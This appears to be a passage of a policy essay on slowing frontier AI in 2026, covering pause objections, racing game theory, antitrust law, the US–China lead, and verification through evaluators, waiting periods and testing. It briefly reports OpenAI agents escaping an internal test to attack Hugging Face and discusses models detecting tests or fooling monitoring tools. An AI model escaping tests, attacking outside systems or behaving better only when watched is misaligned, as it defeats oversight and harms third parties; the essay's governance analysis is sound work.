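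Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this fear gets the priorities wrong. She compares it to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out for fear of never being warm again. She also argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Her reply is strong against the claim that AI would be lost forever, but weaker against the worry about a delay of a few decades, because most people alive today would not live to see the benefits if an AI winter lasted 50 years.

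Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He thinks this is more likely if the pause grows out of a political movement against AI than if officials introduce it for practical reasons. Pacing carries less of this risk than a halt, because companies would keep training and selling new models, and investors would still have something to fund. Existing models would also remain available to doctors and scientists.

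### Stored-up computing power

A pause could also end in a dangerous jump in capabilities. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year. If companies stopped training for two years while factories kept making chips, the first model after the pause could use 16 times as much computing power as the last one before it. Researchers might also have found better algorithms during the pause. Developers would skip the models in between, so society would have no chance to adapt to them. Those models might also have revealed new problems while they were still too weak to do much harm.

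A jump in AI capabilities after a pause would use up part of the time gained. If AI took only six months after a two-year pause to reach the level it would otherwise have reached by the end of those two years, the pause would have delayed that level by only six months, and the final stage of development would be the most rushed. Bostrom thinks this could be riskier than steady progress. In an extreme case, chips might improve so much during a long pause that people could run dangerous models on ordinary home computers, which no government could police.

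Governments could reduce the problem by limiting the size of new training runs after a pause, so that developers had to pass through the intermediate stages. They could also restrict chips and research on algorithms, though this would require much wider controls. Or they could avoid a complete stop. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI and later resume in a worse position, but thinks pacing is different because it spreads progress out, "flattening the curve".

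This objection is also in tension with the fear of an AI winter. If investors abandoned AI during a pause, factories would have little reason to keep making chips for it, and if factories did keep making them, development would probably restart. A pause could go wrong in either way, but the two risks shouldn't simply be added together.

A pause that came too early could also do harm. Bostrom warns that if it seemed pointless, people might refuse another one when they needed it. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* commented that "a bad implementation can make things worse". These are reasons to design a slowdown carefully, and they are stronger arguments against a sudden halt than against modest limits that governments can tighten later.

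### If AI spreads slowly anyway

Some people doubt that a slowdown is necessary because they expect AI to change society slowly anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity. In their view, AI may improve quickly, but businesses, hospitals and governments will take decades to reorganise around it, which gives people time to notice problems and fix them.

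The AI researcher Ege Erdil also expects a slower transition than many insiders do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Erdil saw about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both agreed that the situation called for a serious plan either way, and that a 20% chance of such an upheaval was not very different from a 50% chance.

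Slow adoption would protect people from some dangers more than others. A hospital that takes ten years to trust an AI system won't suffer from its mistakes in the meantime. But OpenAI's agents didn't need to be adopted to attack Hugging Face, because they started the attack from inside a test. If AI companies quickly use AI in their own research, the most dangerous systems could appear while the rest of the economy has hardly changed.

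Slow adoption would also reduce the harm done by a slowdown. If hospitals need ten years to make use of a new model, they lose little when the next one comes a year late. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology should therefore expect a slowdown to do less good than Amodei hopes and less harm than Bostrom fears.

### The case for a full halt

Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Soares (2026) argues in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that if anyone builds AI smarter than humans with anything remotely like current techniques, everyone on Earth will most likely die. In their 2025 book, he and Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Stopping research and limiting chips would also prevent much of the jump in capabilities that might follow a pause.

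They set no end date for the ban. Bostrom thinks they still want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, perhaps with the help of people whose intelligence has been raised through genetic engineering. Their proposal therefore depends on finding a different approach to alignment, and another year or two of work on the current one would not satisfy them.

The break-even calculation helps explain their position. Delaying AI leads to deaths only if AI would have prevented them. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 95% gives AI at most a 5% chance of saving anyone, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by just 0.04 percentage points. In Bostrom's own model, the best choice is to wait about 35 years if the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, and never to launch if the risk doesn't fall. Much of the dispute between Bostrom and those who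 want a halt is therefore about how large the risk is and whether current methods can reduce it.

Lifland wants a pause for a related reason. He doesn't think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping with the research. Making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

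Häggström estimated how much time Anthropic's experiment, a 14-day waiting period after each frontier model, might gain. He assumed that six more generations of models would put AI beyond human control, so the waits would give people 84 more days to live if the outcome stayed the same. He considers it obvious that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever their competitors do. This principle is hard to dispute if one company's restraint delays the disaster, but restraint may not delay it if a less careful rival takes the company's place.

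Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a halt: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic stopped believing that it could be built safely, he writes, "we would stop". He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, and nobody would have that defence if some countries ignored a halt.

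Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely matters most for the dispute with Soares. The benefits of AI are no reason to continue if it will almost certainly kill the people it is supposed to help, and building superintelligence before an authoritarian state does not help if nobody can control the result. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, but doubts that careful work and moderate caution are enough to make the risks acceptable.

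Christiano's position lies between the two. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies move as fast as they can. Christiano wants them to pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment are ready for the next step. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks current methods might work, so the pause could end within a few years. But it would end only when the safety work was done, so it could also last much longer than Amodei's year or two.

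## Why rivals find it hard to slow down alone, and what joint endorsement changes

A company that slows down by itself achieves little if its rivals go on to build the same thing. ABC News notes that the leading AI companies could slow at any time but are held back by competitors at home and abroad, a White House that doesn't want to lose its edge over China, and the pursuit of profit. According to Karpf, Anthropic has boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when talking is enough to solve this problem.

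### A game with two companies

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and they combine profit with the value the companies' leaders place on safety. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

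Both companies do best if both slow. But a company that slows alone gets nothing, because it loses customers and staff while its rival builds the dangerous AI anyway.

If A thinks B will slow with probability p, A expects 4p from slowing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Slowing is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least two-thirds. If A is only 60% confident in B, it expects 2.4 from slowing and 2.6 from racing, so it races. B may reason the same way, in which case both race and get 2, even though both wanted to slow.

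Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. The companies race only because they mistrust each other, so a credible public statement can change what they do. If B's announcement raises A's confidence that B will slow down from 60% to 70%, A expects 2.8 from slowing and 2.7 from racing.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to build superintelligence could dominate the world economy. A then expects 2 + 3p from racing, which is more than 4p whatever p is. Even if A is certain that B will slow, it gets 5 by racing and only 4 by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race and get 2 each. Promises don't change the outcome, because each company would want to break its own.

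A penalty can change that. If a company expects to lose at least 1 for racing, then racing alone yields no more than 4, and neither company gains by abandoning a joint slowdown. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a fine of 4 is enough if inspectors catch one violation in four, while a fine of 2 requires them to catch half.

The companies need less trust in each other when the expected penalty is higher. With a penalty of exactly 1, the slightest doubt about B would make A race. With a penalty of 1.5, A needs to be only 50% confident that B will slow down, and with a penalty of 2, slowing is at least as good for A as racing, whatever B does.

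Which game the companies are playing depends partly on how dangerous their leaders think AI is. Suppose winning the race alone is worth 6 if all goes well and 0 if the AI kills everyone. A leader who puts that risk at 10% values winning at 5.4 and still wants to race against a rival who slows. A leader who puts it at 50% values winning at 3 and would rather slow if the rival does, as in the stag hunt. With these numbers, the preference changes at a risk of one-third, so an executive could sincerely believe in a 10% chance of extinction and still need a penalty to slow down.

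### Whether slowing alone costs so much

Amodei would probably object that a company can benefit from being careful on its own. In his November essay, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices spread because they attract good staff. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

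He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to show that they fit in, which would mislead its rivals about how much those practices matter. A company gives up much less by copying a rival's risk assessments than by delaying its progress for months, so this mechanism is probably least effective at producing the slowdown Amodei now wants.

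Investors did not punish Anthropic for a small slowdown. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the company announced a 14-day waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought these steps would cost the company little.

Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Associated Press that people could judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether they are on time and haven't had a crash. If customers did, the payoff for slowing down alone would be above 0. But airlines and their competitors all have to follow strict safety rules.

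### What the endorsements changed

Some AI leaders had favoured slowing before Amodei's essay appeared. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had a shared set of safety standards.

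But each company also needs to know that its rival believes it is willing to slow. Suppose A is willing to slow and knows that B is willing too. If A suspects that B doubts A's willingness, A will expect B to race, and will therefore race itself. A private conversation between two chief executives might settle this for their two companies, but the other companies wouldn't know what was said. Musk, Altman and Hassabis instead answered the same essay in public on the same day, and each could see that the others had seen it, so their stated support became common knowledge.

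The endorsements also weakened a familiar excuse for building AI that companies consider dangerous. Insiders such as Marks had explained that companies do this partly because less responsible competitors would build it anyway. After 12 September, it was harder for Anthropic or OpenAI to claim that its main American rivals refused to consider slowing down. Altman went further and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as Huamani reports, though this leaves open what Chinese pressure might justify.

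Regulators gained political cover as well. Legislators who propose limits on AI development can expect to be accused of crippling an important industry, but they can now reply that the industry's own leaders asked for limits. This may be the most valuable effect if the payoff from racing alone is 5, because the companies then need a penalty to deter them from racing, and governments are best placed to impose one. But political cover helps only politicians who want to act. The day after the essay, President Trump played down calls to intervene and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

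### Why an endorsement may not be enough

Even in the stag hunt, a company that plans to race has a reason to endorse a slowdown, because its payoff from racing is 3 if its rival slows and only 2 if its rival races. How much an endorsement should raise a rival's confidence therefore depends on how often insincere companies would also endorse. Suppose A starts out 50% confident that B will slow, and a sincere B would endorse the slowdown with probability 0.9. If an insincere B would endorse with probability 0.3, the endorsement raises A's confidence to 75%, which is enough for A to slow. If an insincere B would endorse with probability 0.8, A's confidence rises only to 53%, and A still races.

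Endorsing the essay required very little of the three leaders. Letting evaluators into the company requires more, so Altman's promise to do so is better evidence of sincerity than Musk's three-word statement, though a company could keep that promise and still race its rivals.

The terms, including Altman's loose definition of pacing, were also too vague for rivals to identify a violation. Rivals therefore couldn't punish one, even by criticising the company in public, and none of the endorsements included a penalty.

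Companies outside the agreement make it harder for Anthropic to slow down. Suppose Anthropic is 90% confident that each rival will slow, treats their decisions as independent, and benefits from slowing only if all of them do. With three rivals, its confidence that all will slow is 0.9³, or about 73%, which is above the two-thirds it needs. With a fourth, it drops to just under 66%, and Anthropic races. Meta could be that fourth rival, and since Zuckerberg has publicly rejected a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic's confidence in it would be much lower than 90%.

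### Competition law

American competition law may forbid the obvious solution, a detailed agreement between the companies. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without a detailed inquiry into their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to hold back better AI models looks a lot like a limit on output. Customers would have to wait for a better product, and the companies could save billions on developing it.

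Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption. His legal position was sound, because the ban on agreements doesn't apply to a company that decides on its own to slow down. Several companies can legally make the same decision, provided they don't agree to do so. But this does little to help a company that wants to slow down only if its rivals do.

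In the stag hunt, a public statement is most useful if it convinces a rival that the speaker will slow, but the more it sounds like an offer for the rival to accept, the more it looks like part of an illegal agreement. Eight days after the essay, Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. Their complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's about needing a waiver and Altman's about not waiting for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paying subscribers as the people a slowdown could harm.

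The endorsements were too vague to be strong promises, but their vagueness should help the companies in court. It is hard to prove that they agreed on a restraint when Musk wrote three words and Hassabis said the details needed working through. A precise timetable signed by the same people would have been a stronger promise, but it would also have carried much more legal risk.

Good intentions may not protect the companies either. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that companies can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, which is close to what supporters of pacing believe about AI.

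An antitrust expert raised this case in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), for which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked specialists whether a slowdown agreement should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought it best to regulate AI in advance, and a third suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety under existing law.

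Many of them did want guidance from the authorities. Companies can, for example, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. This would be fairly quick and easy to reverse. It would suit shared safety tests better than a limit on progress, which is legally harder and would slow AI most.

AI companies have nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An American exemption would also have no force in Europe, and Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman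 backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the companies have nobody to ask for one there.

An exemption would let the companies write penalties into a contract that a court could enforce, though it would not create a penalty by itself. If a law limited the pace of capability progress, the companies would not need an agreement with each other, because each would be obeying the government. Companies are generally free to lobby for such a law together.

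### David Sacks's challenge

David Sacks thinks the companies are using safety to bargain for favours. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价* summarises an interview in which he described frontier AI as a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI that leads in market share, revenue growth and model quality. He argued that companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and shouldn't demand exemptions from competition law or liability in return. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, says his challenge comes down to why companies need Washington's permission to slow down.

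A company doesn't need permission to slow down alone, but in both versions of the game, it gets 0 if it slows while its rival races. Both sincere and cynical companies might therefore decline Sacks's challenge.

A better test is who would gain from the rules a company proposes. If every developer had to buy an expensive licence, small companies would suffer most, and the charge of regulatory capture would be plausible. A waiting period for only the most capable models would mainly slow Anthropic and OpenAI and give others time to catch up. The antitrust exemption looks the most suspicious, because two dominant companies could use it to spend less on research and protect their profits. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting an exemption to safety measures and letting a public agency approve each agreement.

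Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Companies that have to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to prevent it. Liability works well for ordinary harm, but a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion in damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the cost, and after an extinction nobody could sue. Mowshowitz calls liability vital but agrees with Amodei that it isn't enough.

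Amodei's November essay also answers part of the charge. He opposes weakening existing liability and writes that complying with AI legislation shouldn't be enough to exempt a company from it. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Someone trying to escape responsibility would be unlikely to ask for these things, but they don't explain the companies' request for an antitrust exemption.

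Sacks and the companies also disagree about how large the danger is. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said, "I think this is becoming a panic." If he is right, the companies can slow down as much as ordinary caution requires and leave the rest to the courts. His position is much harder to defend if an accident could kill everyone, because the public would then be relying on each company to slow down even though its competitors could take advantage of the delay.

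### Racing to the precipice

The two-company game offers only two choices, but a company can also race with more or less care. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus care, wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner with a care level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

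The teams also differ in enmity, the model's term for how much they would mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as the disaster.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each team's best level of care is the range of skill divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier, while taking less care still improves its chance of winning by the same amount.

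If everyone knows everyone's skill, the most care the leader can take without risking its position is its lead in skill divided by the enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 1, and the leader's care is 0.5. The runner-up could then win by reducing its own care to just under 0.3, and it would prefer a 30% chance of a safe victory to none. The leader is secure only if it lowers its care to 0.2, because the runner-up could then overtake it only by taking no care at all, but at that level the chance of disaster is 80%.

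The table gives the probability of disaster when skill ranges from 0 to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised that information makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know they are nearly level take hardly any care, whereas teams that don't know must allow for the chance that they are well ahead, so they take more care. Embedded evaluators can reassure a company's rivals by confirming that it is taking care, but they could make the race worse if they reveal how close the companies are to one another.

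The model assumes that there is a single winner, that teams can't make agreements, and that nobody can punish a careless team, so its percentages are not forecasts of extinction from AI. Its most useful result for the 2026 debate is the connection between a leader's safety and the size of its lead, because Amodei applies much the same reasoning to China.

### China and the length of the American lead

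Amodei says democracies can slow down without China only by as much as they are ahead. The model gives a similar limit when everyone knows everyone's skill and enmity is 1, meaning that each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader can then take care equal to its lead, but no more. Amodei seems to regard a Chinese victory as close to a disaster. Castillo and Chan quote him warning that if China took the lead, America and everyone else would be in "grave danger".

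Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances also affect a country's power. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of them, the United States would probably no longer control it. American companies could take more care if a Chinese lead would matter less than Amodei suggests.

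The lead is easiest to measure in computing power. An Anthropic policy paper describes democracies as having a substantial advantage. According to The Decoder, the paper cites an analysis that expected the Chinese chipmaker Huawei to reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The gap between the United States and China is smaller than the gap between the two companies, because Chinese developers also use smuggled chips and rent American ones in foreign data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a tenfold American advantage as its working figure.

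If the computing power used for the largest models grows fourfold each year, a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of about 20 months. The lead in capabilities appears to be much shorter. The Decoder describes Chinese laboratories as still close to the frontier, and Castillo and Chan write that Chinese models are as capable as American ones by some measures. There is no agreed estimate of this lead in months, so nobody can calculate exactly how much slowing Amodei's limit allows.

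Astral Codex Ten estimates that specific safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%, which a country with ten times the computing power could easily absorb. But a deliberate slowdown causes a longer delay than ordinary safety rules. Lifland and colleagues modelled a 60-to-90-day waiting period with a delay of up to five months. That would fit within a nine-month lead but could use up most of a six-month one.

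America's lead over China might shrink by less than a month for each month that America slows. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, or train their own models on the American models' answers. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as common practice among AI companies. If Chinese developers do rely heavily on distillation, slower American progress would also slow theirs, because they would have less to copy.

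Amodei also wants to lengthen America's lead over China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. If these measures worked, they would give American companies more time for safety. But they also make China less likely to cooperate, and Amodei writes that global pacing requires China's cooperation.

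On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the essay by saying that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest. The state-run *Global Times* was harsher and called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. The objections were mostly to the restrictions on China, and neither response rejected a slowdown itself. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had also recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks.

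Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks America and China each want to make sure the other can't cut them off from essential technology. If America wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" One possible answer is for America to ease some of the restrictions in return for limits it could verify. Amodei instead wants to keep the restrictions while pursuing an agreement, so China would have to slow down and remain behind.

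In November, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that he would support one if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Like a player in the stag hunt, he is willing to stop, but not alone. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious. That would be a far more convincing signal than an endorsement because the United States would give up some of its lead, which would also make pausing first a serious mistake if China kept racing.

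## How a slowdown would be carried out and checked

A company or country that slows down to show good faith has to prove that it has done so. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts training one or how much of its research its models are doing. A slowdown therefore requires a limit and a way to check that it is being followed. Amodei's November essay outlines a plan for this, and OpenAI adopted rules of its own after two accidents.

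### The five principles of the November essay

Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh summarises them roughly as follows:

1. Companies assess the risks every time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models and can block both releases and training.
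3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Companies wait for a set period before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Assessments, tests and evaluators slow a company down only if somebody finds a problem. A waiting period delays the company after every big improvement, even if nothing is wrong. A capability threshold stops only companies whose safety work has fallen behind.

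Anthropic has started to follow parts of this framework voluntarily. Amodei hopes to formalise these steps but, as Parekh notes, he calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore drop any of them without breaking a promise.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators don't limit anything themselves, but without them rivals would have to take each other's word that they were respecting a limit.

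Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators are given access so they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and use it, and talk to staff. A tester who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the company ignored a warning during development.

The consulting firm Accenture became the first partner in September. A month later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

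Six evaluators can read only a small fraction of the transcripts from a frontier AI company's models. When Anthropic looked for security incidents in the summer, it searched about 481 million transcripts. If six evaluators each read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, they would need more than 450 years to finish. They have to rely on samples and AI tools, so a model that could fool those tools might also fool the evaluators.

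Evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which is funded by donations and discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove, largely meets the financial test. But AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them for its research, and it could lose both by publishing a harsh report. Accenture has an interest in the AI industry's growth because its business includes helping other companies adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

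The right to publish is stronger than in earlier arrangements, but still limited. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still remove confidential evidence, as it did from METR's November assessment. METR had the right to disclose that removal and say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to suppress an unfavorable finding unnoticed.

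Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who have legal powers to demand documents and order changes, and whom a bank can't send away. Gyges objects that METR's authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it. A law based on Amodei's third principle could fix this by making evaluators' access compulsory.

Legal powers don't guarantee that a supervisor will get problems fixed in time. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. METR has more freedom than a bank supervisor to disclose what it learns, because supervisors normally keep their findings about a particular bank confidential.

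For companies to trust each other's restraint, evaluators also have to apply the same standards to all of them. METR tested something like this in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Meta was willing to join this short exercise, although its chief executive later rejected a coordinated slowdown.

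### Risk assessments and audits

Existing laws focus on released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. Its risk assessments cover externally deployed models, but they cover internal models only in some cases related to evading oversight. Amodei would require one assessment before training and another before staff use the model. The attack on Hugging Face shows the need for these earlier checks, since OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test.

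At the start of training, the model doesn't exist yet, so a company assessing it has to forecast its abilities from those of earlier models. If training produces an unexpected ability, the assessment may be out of date before anybody reads it. Evaluators who follow the training could notice the new ability sooner than an auditor who returns only after training ends.

A company also writes its own assessment, often by standards it has set for itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 criteria, adapted from other high-risk industries, to assess what each framework commits its company to. They note that lawmakers increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. If a law only required companies to follow their own frameworks, a company could easily weaken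 its obligations by changing its framework. Anthropic changed its framework when it dropped its commitment to unilaterally slow down or stop.

Outside review can improve an assessment. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, the second of which took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. But if Anthropic had refused to change anything, METR could not have stopped it. METR could only have objected publicly, as it did when it agreed that the July models were low-risk but criticised the evidence.

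Amodei wants "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A tester who can block a model has much more influence than one who can only publish an opinion, but also has to decide how much evidence is enough. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of catching it. Testers would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance, and a widely used model could perform that many within minutes of its release.

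This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it detects a test and behaves better, more tests won't help much. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests make companies easier to compare, but they also give models and developers more chances to learn what the tester is looking for.

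### Waiting periods

Anthropic set its own waiting period at 14 days. During that time, it won't use a model that advances the frontier for research into making future models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security work. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he said that Anthropic might lengthen its wait and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

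A wait of a given length slows progress less when each generation of models takes longer to develop. If a generation takes 90 days and all work on the next one stops during the wait, a 14-day wait stretches each generation to 104 days and cuts the pace of progress by 14/104, or about 13%. In general, the cut is the length of the wait divided by the new total time. The table shows the cut for three development times.

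| Wait | Generation takes 180 days | 90 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 13% | 32% |
| 60 days | 25% | 40% | 67% |
| 90 days | 33% | 50% | 75% |

The same wait has a bigger effect when development is faster, so it is well suited to preventing runaway recursive self-improvement. If AI became good enough at research to build its successor in a day, a chain of models each helping to build the next could go through hundreds of generations a year, but a 60-day wait would limit it to about six.

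These percentages are upper limits, because development doesn't stop during a wait. Researchers keep running experiments and improving algorithms, using the previous generation of models. If they work at half their usual speed without the new model, they do seven days of work during a 14-day wait. The next generation then takes 97 days instead of 90, and the pace falls by only 7%.

| Wait, if a generation takes 90 days | All work stops | Work continues at half speed | Work continues at 80% speed |
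|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 7% | 3% |
| 60 days | 40% | 25% | 12% |
| 90 days | 50% | 33% | 17% |

Half speed is probably too low an estimate. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. If AI's help caused the whole increase, taking away a year's improvement in AI tools would halve the pace. A waiting period takes away only the latest generation of tools, so the 80% column may be more accurate. In that case, Anthropic's 14 days of waiting would slow the company by around 3%.

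The effect is smaller still if the company would have waited anyway. If it normally spent ten days testing a model before letting researchers use it, a 14-day wait would add only four days. But the effect could grow over time, because the newest model will matter more to research as AI takes over more of the work.

A company could get around a waiting period by improving its models in many small steps, none of which produces a "significantly more capable" model. Lawmakers could close that gap by measuring the total improvement since the last wait. Separating safety research from capability research would be harder. Capability researchers might use software that a new model wrote for a safety team, or a better training method that it found during work on making a model more honest. Evaluators could check who used the model and for what, but they would need enough technical skill to judge the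 purpose of borderline projects and recognise when a "safety" project was mainly making the next model stronger.

### Delayed training runs and capability thresholds

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory in January.

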